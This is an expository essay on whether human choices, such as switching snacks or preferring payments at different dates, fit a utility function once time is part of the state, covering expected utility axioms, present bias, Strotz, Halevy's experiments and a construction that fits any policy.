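# Whether human behaviour fits a utility function once time is part of the state

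## The claim and the terms it uses

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that a person chooses an available outcome with the highest number. Economists use these functions to model what people buy, save and put off. Philosophers use them to ask what makes a set of preferences coherent. Scholars disagree about whether people have utility functions. Some doubt it partly because people choose differently at different times.

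Suppose a caterer visits Anna's office on 1 October to take orders for free snacks on the afternoon of 8 October. Anna can have an apple, a bag of crisps or a chocolate bar, and she orders the apple. On 8 October the caterer brings all three and tells her she can still have whichever she likes, and she takes the chocolate. Between the apple and the chocolate, she would have paid ten cents on each day to get the one she chose, so she is not picking at random between snacks she likes equally. Her switch is not unusual. When Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, made much the same offer to 200 employees in Amsterdam, most of those who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack on the day.

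One view is that Anna has no utility function. To fit her order, a function must give the apple a higher number than the chocolate, but to fit what she took a week later, it must give the chocolate the higher number, and no single assignment does both. The opposing view is that she has a utility function that depends on time. An apple picked a week ahead and an apple picked on the spot are then different options, so each can have its own number.

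The claim that human behaviour fits a utility function once time is part of the state has had blunt defenders. *Morality is not about willpower*, a 2011 essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that one can construct a utility function to fit a person's behaviour "no matter how your brain produces that behavior", adding parameters until the fit is as close as one likes. One reader replied that utility theorists had proved that behaviour fits a utility function only if the person's preferences obey certain axioms, and that the economist Maurice Allais and others had shown that people's preferences do not. Another reader accepted that the function could be constructed but called it overfitted to the point of uselessness. Kaj Sotala, in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), had already conceded that such a function could exist but doubted that it was a good model of a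 human being. These writers are not all answering the same question, partly because of the terms they use.

### Anna's case in exact terms

An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to, and the theorist decides how finely to describe it. "An apple", "an apple on 8 October" (a dated outcome) and "an apple on 8 October, picked on 1 October" can all be outcomes. Much of the dispute over Anna depends on which description the theorist chooses.

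A state is a description of Anna and her surroundings at one moment, such as half past four, with Anna hungry and three snacks on a tray. A fuller description would add the date, or the order slip with "apple" written on it, which is a trace of what she did the week before. A history is the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end, so Anna's includes the order, the week in between, the change of mind and whatever comes after. The menu is the set of options available for a single choice. A policy specifies what she would do after every possible past, so it covers far more than her history, including what she would have taken on 8 October if she had ordered crisps the week before or had just eaten a large lunch.

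Arguments about people like Anna often blur the distinction between behaviour, dispositions and preferences. Her behaviour is what she did, which was to order an apple and take chocolate. Her dispositions are what she would do, including on menus she never meets. Her preferences are what she wants, and they may differ from both, since Anna may judge even while unwrapping the chocolate that the apple would have been better. Many economists use "preference" for choices or for dispositions to choose, a position called revealed preference theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice and is distinct from it.

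Whether preferences are choices or judgements affects which requirements people meet. Completeness, for example, requires that for any two options the person ranks one at least as high as the other. People meet this requirement automatically if preferences are just choices, because a person who faces two options ends up with one of them, but they may well fail it if preferences are judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people reach the age of sixty, where someone could reasonably have no view. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the person could fill any gaps in their ranking without breaking the other requirements.

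### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose that on 1 October Anna ranks the apple above the crisps, the crisps above the chocolate, and the apple above the chocolate. Her ranking is complete because it covers every pair. It is also transitive, meaning that if she ranks one snack at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third. We can turn the ranking into a utility function by giving each snack a number equal to how many snacks she ranks no higher than it, counting the snack itself. The apple gets 3, the crisps 2 and the chocolate 1. On any menu of these snacks, the snack with the highest number is the one she ranks highest.

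The same count works for any finite list. If *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, then by transitivity *x* also ranks at least as high as everything that *y* does, so the number for *x* is no smaller. If *x* ranks strictly above *y*, the number for *x* is larger by at least one, because *x* itself adds to the count for *x* but not to the count for *y*. Options that tie get equal numbers. Without completeness, the numbers would imply comparisons that the person did not make. Conversely, any ranking that a utility function represents is complete and transitive, because the order of numbers is. For a finite set of options, then, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 7 and −4 would represent Anna's ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1.

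Now let her rank the apple above the crisps, the crisps above the chocolate, and the chocolate above the apple. Writing *u* for the utility function, the numbers would have to satisfy

*u*(apple) > *u*(crisps) > *u*(chocolate) > *u*(apple),

which makes the number for the apple larger than itself. No assignment can do that. Anna's actual choices, with the snacks described simply as "apple" and "chocolate", form the shortest possible cycle, apple above chocolate and chocolate above apple. (Her readiness to pay ten cents matters here. Without it one could give the two snacks equal numbers and fit both choices.)

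Even careful people can have preferences that form a cycle. Someone comparing three cars might judge one pair by speed, another by safety and the third by looks, and some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why such comparisons should be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the person sees a car, the car's description should record the change, and if it doesn't, transitivity holds. He repairs the ranking by splitting one option into two, just as the defender of Anna's utility function splits options by date.

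Comparing gambles by their averages makes sense only if the distances between the snacks' numbers mean something, not just their order. Suppose one coin toss decides between snacks numbered 2 and 4, and another between snacks numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four snacks in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, so the second looks better.

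The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring such distances by the person's preferences over gambles. We can set the apple's utility at 1 and the chocolate's at 0. If Anna likes getting a bag of crisps for certain exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the apple and a 1/4 chance of the chocolate, the crisps have utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This sum is the gamble's expected utility, the average of its possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If we had instead set the chocolate at 1 and the apple at 5, the crisps would have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from the chocolate to the apple.

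In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over gambles fit expected utility maximisation exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. The result assumes that the set of outcomes is finite and that the person can compare every gamble built from them.

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person ranks one at least as high as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
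- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she ranks A at least as high as B, she also ranks a gamble that yields A with some probability, and C otherwise, at least as high as one that yields B with that same probability, and C otherwise.

"Having a utility function" can mean that some assignment of numbers gives the highest number on each menu to the option the person chooses, or that she maximises expected utility under some assignment. Completeness and transitivity are enough for the first, weaker claim when there are finitely many outcomes. The stronger claim needs all four axioms. The LessWrong reader who appealed to Allais was relying on independence, an axiom many people violate when they choose between Allais's gambles. Those violations are evidence against the stronger claim, at least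 when the gambles are described in the usual way, but not against the weaker claim, which is where the argument about Anna begins.

### The argument, and four ways in which it might be trivial

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anna's choice on 1 October and her choice on 8 October are choices between different outcomes, because the full description of an outcome includes the date on which she chooses it.
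2. Choices contradict each other only when a chain of them leads back to the outcome where it started. Choices that have no outcome in common form no such chain, so Anna's two choices cannot contradict each other.
3. Finitely many choices that do not contradict each other fit into a complete and transitive ranking, and every such ranking of finitely many outcomes has a utility function.
4. Therefore some utility function fits everything that Anna does.

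The date in step 1 has to be the date of choice, because the date of eating is 8 October on both occasions and so can't distinguish them. With the date of choice included, the utility function can assign 1 to the apple and 0 to the other two snacks when she chooses on 1 October, and 1 to the chocolate and 0 to the other two when she chooses on 8 October. In the comments on Sotala's essay, Tim Tyler extended this method to any agent by assigning 1 to the action the agent takes at each moment and 0 to all others.

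Steps 2 and 3 are hard to fault. The argument depends on whether a theorist may, as in step 1, count two outcomes as different merely because Anna chose them on different days. *Morality is not about willpower* seems unclear about how far to take this. It claims that a utility function can fit anyone's behaviour, but soon afterwards warns off readers whose behaviour no utility function can model. There are no such readers if the theorist may draw distinctions between outcomes without limit.

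Critics more often call the conclusion trivial than false. They use "trivial" for at least four different complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

The complaint may be that the claim rules out no observed behaviour. If Anna had stuck with the apple or taken the crisps on 8 October, a utility function would have fitted that too. The critic is right about this as long as Anna makes one choice at each date and the outcome includes the date of choice.

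The claim still rules out some dispositions when time is part of the state, contrary to the stronger complaint that it rules out none. Suppose that at half past four on 8 October Anna would choose an apple over crisps, crisps over chocolate, and chocolate over an apple, and would pay ten cents for her pick each time. All three choices have the same date and time, so including these in the outcomes does not remove the cycle. A defender who wanted to fit a utility function to her choices would have to add something else to the description, perhaps the menu, and would need a separate argument that this is legitimate.

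Or the critic may mean that the function predicts nothing, which is true of some functions but not others. The function that gives 1 to the chocolate picked on 8 October, and has no entries for later dates, doesn't help predict what Anna will do on 15 October. Another function ranks chocolate above fruit whenever she is choosing for the same afternoon, and fruit above chocolate whenever she is choosing for a later day. It fits the same two choices and predicts that she will order fruit again and swap it for chocolate again. The reader who spoke of overfitting meant the date-by-date kind, and gave the example of a person with infinite utility for whatever he does and zero for everything else.

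Finally, the complaint may be that the function carries no information about what Anna wants. She might have stopped wanting apples during the week and enjoyed the chocolate, or she might have given in to temptation and would have thanked the caterer for refusing to let her switch. Her choices are the same in both cases, so a utility function based only on those choices assigns the same numbers.

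## Date of the outcome, delay, and date of the choice

Time can enter the description of an outcome as the date the outcome occurs, the delay before it occurs, or the date the person chooses. These are easy to mix up because any two determine the third. If Anna chose on 1 October and her snack came on 8 October, the delay was a week. When she chose again on 8 October, the date of the outcome was the same, but the date of choice was a week later and there was no delay. We can't tell from her case alone which of these two changes led her to choose differently.

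### Ten units or twelve

Suppose Ben values anything he gets immediately in full, and multiplies the value of anything later by 0.7, however long the delay. Economists call this extra weight on the immediate *present bias*. Ben can have 10 units of something he enjoys on day 10, or 12 units on day 11.

If he chooses on day 0, both options lie in the future. The 10 units are worth 7 to him and the 12 units are worth 8.4, so he picks the 12. If he chooses on day 10, the 10 units are immediate and worth 10, while the 12 units are still a day away and worth 8.4, so he picks the 10.

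No utility function over dated outcomes fits both choices. The choice on day 0 requires *u*(12, day 11) > *u*(10, day 10), and the choice on day 10 requires the opposite. If we add the date of choice, there are four outcomes, and we can use Ben's valuations as their utilities.

| Date of choice | 10 units on day 10 | 12 units on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 8.4 |

In each row, Ben picks the option with the higher number. Options from different rows never appear on the same menu, so none of his choices can test a comparison between rows. We could multiply the bottom row by a thousand and the function would fit his choices just as well.

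We could also have described each of Ben's options by its size and delay, without the calendar date. Ten units in ten days would get a utility of 7, twelve units in eleven days 8.4, ten units now 10, and twelve units tomorrow 8.4. Unlike the table, this function also covers later dates, as does the rule that ranked chocolate first whenever Anna chose for the same afternoon.

Now keep Ben at day 0 and offer him a different pair of choices. Between 10 units today and 12 tomorrow, he takes the 10, because 10 is more than 8.4. Between 10 units on day 10 and 12 on day 11, he takes the 12, because 8.4 is more than 7. He looks as if he has contradicted himself, since both times he could get two more units by waiting one more day. But the four dated outcomes are all different, and a single function gives each of them a number:

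*u*(10, day 0) = 10, *u*(12, day 1) = 8.4, *u*(10, day 10) = 7, *u*(12, day 11) = 8.4.

Much of the laboratory evidence on impatience has this form. In the typical design, described in *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013), the experimenter asks what sum today a person finds as good as $50 in a month, and then what sum in a month she finds as good as $50 in two months. If the sum today is smaller, researchers often conclude that she is present-biased and will go back on her plans. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) notes that such answers are not inconsistent in themselves. An experiment that takes place on a single day can at most give grounds for predicting a preference reversal, and the prediction assumes that on day 10 Ben will treat "today or tomorrow" as he did on day 0.

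### Birthdays and distances

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained why economists had paid so little attention to the difference between a date and a delay. His example was the pleasure of drinking champagne on the coming 26 September. He might give it extra weight because that day was his birthday, or less weight because it was a long way off. As the day approached, a weight based on the delay would probably rise, but one based on the birthday would stay the same. Most theories of his time held the present date fixed, so the difference had no consequences, because each date then has only one delay and any weighting by delay can be rewritten as a weighting by date.

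Strotz let the present date move. In his model a person ranks whole plans of consumption, and the value of a plan on the date of choice *τ* is

*U*(*τ*) = the sum, over all days *t*, of *λ*(*t* − *τ*) × *u*(*C*(*t*), *t*).

(He used an integral over continuous time, but a sum over days works the same way.) Here *C*(*t*) is consumption on day *t*. The function *u* measures the enjoyment it gives, and because *u* also depends on *t*, the same consumption can give more enjoyment on a birthday. The weight *λ* depends only on the delay, *t* − *τ*. Ben's *λ* is 1 at a delay of zero and 0.7 at every other delay. As the days pass, *u* for a given date stays the same, but the weight on that date can change because the delay gets shorter.

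Adding up each day's enjoyment assumes what economists call additive separability. Strotz later relaxed this assumption by letting enjoyment on one day depend on consumption on other days, and his main result still held.

That result concerns people who reconsider their plans as time goes on. Strotz asked which of them would stick to their original plan. Suppose someone decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. If the two years have the same relative weight for her in 1957 as in 1956, she will confirm her decision in 1957. For this to hold at every date, moving the date of choice must multiply all the weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Only powers of a constant meet this condition, so the weights must be *λ*(*d*) = *k*^*d*, where *d* is the delay. Each further day of delay then reduces the weight by the same proportion.

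With *k* = 0.9, for instance, waiting one more day for 12 units is as good as getting 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 units a day sooner, which is better than getting 10. This is true whether the wait begins today or in ten days, so the person chooses the 12 on day 0 and sticks with it on day 10. Ben's relative weighting of the two days changes as they get closer. On day 0 he gives both day 10 and day 11 a weight of 0.7, but on day 10 he gives day 10 a weight of 1 and day 11 a weight of 0.7.

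Strotz saw no reason to expect people to discount at a constant rate, and supposed that most are born with a tendency to overweight the near future. Someone who knows this about himself has two strategies. He can bind himself in advance, as Strotz did when he had his salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. Or he can accept that he will abandon some plans and choose the best of the plans that he will actually carry out. On day 0, Ben values the 12 units at 1.4 more than the 10 units he will otherwise end up taking, so he would give up anything less than 1.4 units on the spot to lock in the 12. (Whether someone else could profit from his changes of mind, and what that would prove, is a separate matter.)

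Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", each with his own discount function. Someone who claims that Ben has one utility function can write the same mathematics as a single function that takes the date of choice as an input. No menu ever mixes options with different dates of choice, so Ben's behaviour can't show whether he has one function that includes the date or a separate function for each day, and to that extent putting time in the state is a choice of notation.

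### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Deciding between delay and the date of the choice matters more, because they fit different people. Halevy separates the possibilities with three properties of preferences, which we can identify from three of Ben's choices.

| Choice | Made on | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Near choice | Day 0 | 10 units on day 0, or 12 on day 1 |
| Advance choice | Day 0 | 10 units on day 10, or 12 on day 11 |
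| Later choice | Day 10 | 10 units on day 10, or 12 on day 11 |

*Stationarity* means that moving both outcomes by the same number of days, without changing the date of choice, doesn't change their ranking. A person with stationary preferences gives the same answer to the near choice and the advance choice.

*Time invariance* means that the ranking of outcomes stays the same when their dates and the date of choice move by the same amount. A person offered the same outcomes at a later date, with the same delays, therefore makes the same choice.

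*Time consistency* means that a person ranks outcomes with fixed dates the same way whether they choose in advance or later.

Any two of these properties imply the third. If the near choice agrees with both the advance choice and the later choice, those two must agree with each other, and the same goes for the other combinations. Halevy's general proof, which covers all amounts and dates, combines the definitions in this way. Ben answers 10, 12 and 10, so his preferences are time-invariant but neither stationary nor time-consistent.

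The properties also determine how much the description of an outcome must include. A function of dated outcomes can fit the three answers only if the advance choice and the later choice agree, which is time consistency. If we describe outcomes by amount and delay instead, the near choice and the later choice offer identical options, so the function can fit only if preferences are time-invariant.

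| Near, advance and later answers | Dated outcomes | Amount and delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12 | Fits | Fits |
| 10, 12, 12 | Fits | Does not fit |
| 10, 12, 10 | Does not fit | Fits |
| 12, 12, 10 | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Someone who answers 10, 12 and 12 may have a reason to want the units on day 0, such as a birthday. She never disagrees with her earlier self. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point with preferences for wine on a particular day, and concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. Someone who answers 12, 12 and 10 might have run short between day 0 and day 10. Neither the date of the outcome nor the delay captures that change, so a function that fits her has to include the date of choice or something that changed along with it.

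Millner (2018) argues that time consistency without time invariance is what allows a group to stick to its decisions. Suppose that Clara doesn't discount at all and Dan halves the value of a thing for each day he has to wait. Each of them is consistent. Between 10 units and 12 a day later, Clara always wants the 12 and Dan always wants the 10. They decide together by averaging their valuations. For today against tomorrow, the averages are 10 and 9, so they take the 10. For day 10 against day 11, Dan's valuations have shrunk almost to nothing, so the averages are about 5 and 6, and they choose the 12. When day 10 comes, they will switch to the 10 units if they work out new averages, but stick with the 12 if they keep using the averages from day 0. In the second case they are time-consistent but not time-invariant, because they treat day 10 differently from the way they treated day 0.

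### Students who chose twice

To find out which properties people's preferences have, an experimenter has to question the same people more than once. Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In week 0, each student made the near choice by filling in a list that offered $100 immediately or a sum a week later, with the later sum rising from $99 to $110 in steps of a dollar. The row where the student switched to the later sum showed how much extra she needed for waiting. For the advance choice, also made in week 0, a second list offered $100 in four weeks or the same range of sums in five weeks. Four weeks later, the students made the later choice by filling in a list for "now or in a week" again. They also filled in versions with a tenth of the money, which gave similar results.

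The students in the main experiment knew that they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide whether their earlier or later answers counted. Some might therefore have given the same answer twice as a hedge. Halevy repeated the experiment with other students and a five-week gap. He told them only that there would be a second part, and then paid them according to their later answers. The analysis covers 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the repeat.

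We can sort Halevy's counts by the kind of function that fits each student's answers.

| What fits | Main experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of function | 41 | 22 |
| Only a function of dated outcomes | 15 | 3 |
| Only a function of amount and delay | 12 | 6 |
| Neither | 49 | 28 |

A function of dated outcomes fits about half of the students in the main experiment (56 out of 117), and a function of amount and delay fits 53. For 49 students (42 per cent), and for 47 per cent in the repeat, the function must also include the date of the choice. Of those 49, 25 gave matching answers to both lists in week 0 and changed only in week 4, so they would have looked normal in an experiment confined to week 0.

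Some of these changes must be noise. A student who hesitates between two neighbouring rows may choose one in week 0 and the other in week 4 without any real change of preference. When Halevy treated answers one row apart as agreeing, the share of time-consistent students rose from 48 to 60 per cent, and the group that neither function fits shrank from 49 students to 36, still almost a third of the total.

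People like Ben were rare. Only 3 of the 117 students, and 5 of the 59 in the repeat, combined time invariance with his kind of impatience about the present. Among the 61 time-inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 became more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily be due to chance. The averages are also evidence against delay as the explanation. In week 0, students switched at $103.68 on average for a wait that started at once, and at $104.21 for a wait that started in week 4. When week 4 came, they switched at $104.92. The delays were the same as for the near choice in week 0, but students wanted more for waiting, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

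Halevy suggests two reasons for such patterns. A student might doubt at first that the experimenter will pay, and so take the money now. She may also expect that, if the money is there in week 4, she will be happy to wait another week. If she then does wait, her answers are consistent but not stationary. Another student might run out of cash between the two sessions. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every row in week 0 or in week 4, turning down even $110 a week later, and only 4 of the 25 had time-invariant preferences. A shortage of money would explain these students' choices but not the whole result, since 41 of the remaining 92 students were time-inconsistent.

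Other researchers who went back to the same people and offered them money have found little present bias. Halevy cites Read, Frederick and Airoldi, who found no evidence of the discounting that would produce it, and Giné and colleagues, who found only limited evidence in a field study in Malawi.

### Work instead of money

Augenblick and colleagues doubt that choices about money are a good test of impatience. Someone who can borrow or save outside the laboratory doesn't need to receive a payment on the day she wants to spend it, so her choice of payment date may reflect the interest rate available to her rather than her impatience. A tedious task is harder to move to another day, and she feels the effort on the day she does it.

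In a seven-week experiment at Berkeley, 102 participants worked at two jobs, transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1 the participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3, and in week 2 they divided them again. Doing one task fewer in week 2 meant doing 0.5 to 1.5 more in week 3, depending on the rate. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, however they had divided the work. Participants did ten tasks of each job before every decision, so the work was always fresh in their minds and that part of the state stayed the same.

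The 80 people in the main analysis assigned about 9 per cent more tasks to week 2 when they decided a week ahead than when they decided on the day. They showed far less present bias when they divided money between dates. On Ben's scale, 1 means no present bias and Ben has 0.7. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a factor of 0.974 for money, and 0.988 using only choices with a three-week gap. The 2015 version of *Working over Time* draws the same contrast between money and effort.

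In week 4 the participants could make their advance decision more likely to take effect than the one they would make on the day. When this cost nothing, 59 per cent chose it, and people who had shown present bias were more likely to do so. This is evidence that their changes of mind were not just noise, because people who expected only noise would have had no reason to favour the earlier decision. But demand disappeared once there was a price, whereas Strotz expected people to pay to bind themselves, and Ben would have done so.

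Halevy has reservations about this experiment because the two decisions differed in more than their date. Participants made the advance decision in the laboratory and the later one online. During the first three weeks, the advance decision also had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect, while the later decision had a nine-in-ten chance. People may treat an almost certain consequence differently from an unlikely one even when the delay is the same.

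Reddinger (2025) supports the suspicion that certainty matters. He asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days in advance with choices made when work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. If that holds up, experiments that randomly select which decision counts may underestimate present bias. Halevy's main experiment, which used a coin toss, could be one of them, although it tested choices about money rather than work.

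People may also put off work because they are too optimistic about the future. In the experiments Gibson reports, participants' reactions to information about their own past choices ruled out present bias as the only source of time inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. Someone who learns how often she has put work off may plan differently next time, even if the tasks and delays are the same. A state that records only the date and the delay would leave out what she has learned.

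### Hunger and the rest of the state

Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment in Amsterdam shows how to include more of a person's situation. To vary hunger, they had employees order snacks either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and delivered the snacks a week later at one of those two times, which gave four groups of 50.

| When ordering | When the snack came | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Switched, out of those who ordered fruit |
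|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% |

Among people who ordered just after lunch, 56 per cent ordered something unhealthy when they expected the snack late in the afternoon, but only 26 per cent did when they expected it after lunch. A theorist can account for this difference by treating each snack as two outcomes, such as crisps eaten when hungry and crisps eaten when full. Few people would object to that, since crisps taste better when people are hungry.

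Among people whose snack would come just after lunch, 44 per cent of those who were hungry when they ordered chose something unhealthy, against 26 per cent of those who were full. Both groups chose from the same snacks, for the same time of day, a week ahead. No description of the snack or of the circumstances in which they would eat it can account for this difference, so the state has to include how hungry they were when they chose. Read and van Leeuwen think the difference arises because hungry people find it hard to imagine not being hungry. But a utility function that includes hunger at the time of choice fits the orders whether or not they were a mistake.

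The switch to unhealthy snacks remains even when the state includes hunger at both times. Among people who were full on both occasions, the share choosing fruit fell from 74 per cent when they ordered to about 30 per cent when they took the snack. Among those who were hungry on both occasions, it fell from 22 per cent to about 8. In every group, at most 8 per cent of those who had ordered something unhealthy switched to fruit, so people weren't just changing their minds at random. If time of day is a good measure of hunger, then hunger can't account for the reversal, and we have to put the delay or the date of choice back into the state.

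Delay could produce the switch even though an apple and a chocolate bar arrive at the same moment, because their benefits arrive at different times. Read and van Leeuwen give the example of a healthy option worth 25 in the period when the person gets it and 200 in the next, and an unhealthy option worth 100 in each. They use a factor of 0.5, but Ben's 0.7 gives the same result. If the snacks are on the table, the healthy one is worth 25 + 0.7 × 200 = 165, less than the unhealthy one at 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 170. If both are still a period away, every benefit lies in the future, so the healthy one is worth more, at 0.7 × 225 = 157.5 against 0.7 × 200 = 140.

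The experiment can't show that delay was responsible for the change. Nobody chose a snack to eat on the spot in the first week, so there is no earlier immediate choice to compare with the one made on the day. The employees' preferences were not time-consistent, but they may have been time-invariant.

People's earlier orders seem to have influenced what they finally took. Two groups were full when their snacks came, and they chose from the same tray. About 30 per cent took fruit in the group that had also been full when ordering, compared with about 18 per cent in the group that had been hungry. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people used their earlier order as a starting point. Many employees felt they should take what they had ordered, until the experimenters reminded them that they were free to choose. Read and van Leeuwen noticed the pattern only afterwards, so the evidence for it is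 weaker than for the effects they set out to test. If the pattern is real, a state that includes only the date, the delay and the person's hunger leaves out what she ordered a week ago, which also affects her choice.

Each employee experienced only one of the four combinations of hunger, so these comparisons between groups suggest how the average person would respond to being hungry, not how any one employee would. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment that manipulated hunger more directly. After either fasting for ten hours or eating within the past two, participants chose between chocolate bars now and a larger number after a wait of between an hour and a year. Hungry people were less willing to wait. Hunger therefore changes how much delay matters as well as how attractive food is, so a theorist who puts hunger and delay into the state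 can't treat them as separate adjustments.

Hunger has an advantage over the date of the choice as an addition to the state, because it recurs. If Anna orders chocolate when she is hungry and fruit when she is full, a function that includes her hunger predicts her next order, and she can prove the prediction wrong by ordering something else.

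## How to build a utility function for any behaviour

Delay, hunger and the date of choice each explain some changes of mind but not others. A theorist can avoid searching for the right addition by treating the whole history, from the first state to the last action, as the outcome. Any behaviour then fits some utility function, which we can construct in a few steps.

### The recipe

The recipe starts from a deterministic policy, meaning one that prescribes exactly one action after each possible past.

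1. List every history that could occur, including those the person would never bring about.
2. For each action in a history, check whether the policy prescribes it after everything that has happened up to then.
3. Give the history a utility of 1 if every action passes this check, and 0 if any action fails it.

Suppose Eva walks to work on two days, and each day she can go round a lake by the left path (L) or the right path (R). Her policy is to go left on day 1 and, on day 2, to repeat whichever path she took on day 1. There are four possible histories.

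| History | Keeps to the policy on day 1 | Keeps to the policy on day 2 | 0–1 utility | Number of days kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, then L | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| L, then R | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| R, then L | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| R, then R | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Eva's policy maximises the 0–1 utility. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1. If Eva follows her policy, every action she takes is the one it prescribes, so her history gets 1. This holds even if events outside her control, such as rain, change which path she takes, because a full policy specifies what she does in those cases too. Her expected utility is therefore 1 whatever the probabilities are. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy is, so it works for any other policy, however self-destructive.

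An even simpler function also fits everyone's behaviour. If every history has a utility of 5, all of Eva's options tie for the highest utility, so anything she does fits. Eva's readiness to pay ten cents for her usual path would rule out this constant function, just as Anna's ten cents ruled out equal numbers for the apple and the chocolate.

The 0–1 function is more informative, because it makes going right on day 1 strictly worse than going left, but it still leaves ties. Suppose Eva absent-mindedly goes right on day 1. Both histories still open to her have a utility of 0, so either path on day 2 would maximise the function, although her policy is to go right again. Someone who goes left on both days, and would go left on day 2 whatever had happened on day 1, gets the same 0–1 column as Eva. The function fits both people's behaviour but omits the difference in what they would do on day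 2 after going right on day 1.

We can recover that part by counting the days on which she follows her policy, as in the last column. Going left twice still has the highest utility, 2. After a mistaken R on day 1, going right again now gives 1 and going left gives 0, so the function fits her policy there too.

Counting day by day can go wrong if the person's actions affect how long the history lasts. For example, someone might sign up for a ten-day course with a policy of dropping out on day 1 but, if she is still there on day 2, attending until the end. Dropping out ends the history and earns 1. Staying on day 1 breaks the policy and earns nothing that day, but she can then follow the policy for nine more days and earn 9. The function meant to fit her therefore ranks staying above dropping out.

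One remedy is to make any departure from the policy forfeit all later utility. Staying on day 1 is then worth 0, so dropping out has higher utility. But the ties return after a mistake, because all her options are then worth 0. Shrinking weights avoid both problems. For example, following the policy could earn 1 on day 1, 1/3 on day 2, 1/9 on day 3, and so on. All the later days together are worth at most half of the present one, so a departure always loses more utility than it can gain, however long the history lasts and whatever has happened before.

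The recipe needs a deterministic policy because a function of histories can't make tossing a coin strictly best. If Eva chose between two paths by tossing a coin, her expected utility would be the average of the two paths' expected utilities, which is never higher than the better of them. Tossing is therefore optimal only if the paths have equal expected utility. A theorist can avoid this problem by counting the result of the toss as part of Eva's past. The policy then prescribes one path after heads and another after tails, so it is deterministic and the recipe applies.

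### Tyler, Dewey and Shah

Tim Tyler used a version of this construction in 2010 to argue against Kaj Sotala's claim that a person's utility function might exist but would be insanely complex. In the comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, he proposed taking any computable model of a person, whether or not it mentions utility, and putting a "wrapper" round it. The model receives what the person senses and outputs an action. The wrapper lists the actions currently possible, assigns 1 to the model's output and 0 to the rest, and carries out the action with the highest number. The wrapped model behaves exactly like the original and is only slightly more complex, so Tyler concluded that complexity was no objection to human utility functions.

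Another reader replied that utilities belong to outcomes, not decisions, because a decision's outcome also depends on what other people do. Tyler answered that an agent controls only its actions and can base them only on its senses and memories. The version with histories doesn't need this defence, because a history is an outcome that includes whatever other people did.

An early version of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) contains the construction in terms of histories, although the later version seems to omit it. Dewey was comparing designs for artificial agents. He thought he could say how agents that maximise a reward signal would behave, and he wanted to do the same for agents that maximise a utility function over their whole record of actions and observations. The construction showed him that this second class has no characteristic behaviour, because any agent can be written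 in that form and so the only behaviour common to the class is behaviour common to all agents.

Rohin Shah similarly argued in 2018 that behaviour with no recognisable goal also maximises some utility function. He was disputing the second step of an argument that a highly capable AI would satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and would therefore pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a function that returns 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation. Shah didn't claim the point was original and cited an earlier paper, probably *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan for learning reward functions from a system's users.

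Tyler thought the construction counted in favour of utility functions, while Dewey and Shah used it to show how little follows from having one. The mathematics supports Dewey and Shah, because if every policy maximises some function of histories, learning that a person maximises one tells us nothing new about her. The claim becomes informative when we restrict the function, and the most common restriction in economics is that the function must be a sum over dates.

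### Why the date alone is not enough

Suppose each path has its own utility on each day, *u*₁ on day 1 and *u*₂ on day 2, and the utility of a history is the sum. This is additive separability, which Strotz assumed in the first version of his model. *u*₁ and *u*₂ can differ as much as we like, so Eva could love the left-hand path on Mondays and hate it on Tuesdays.

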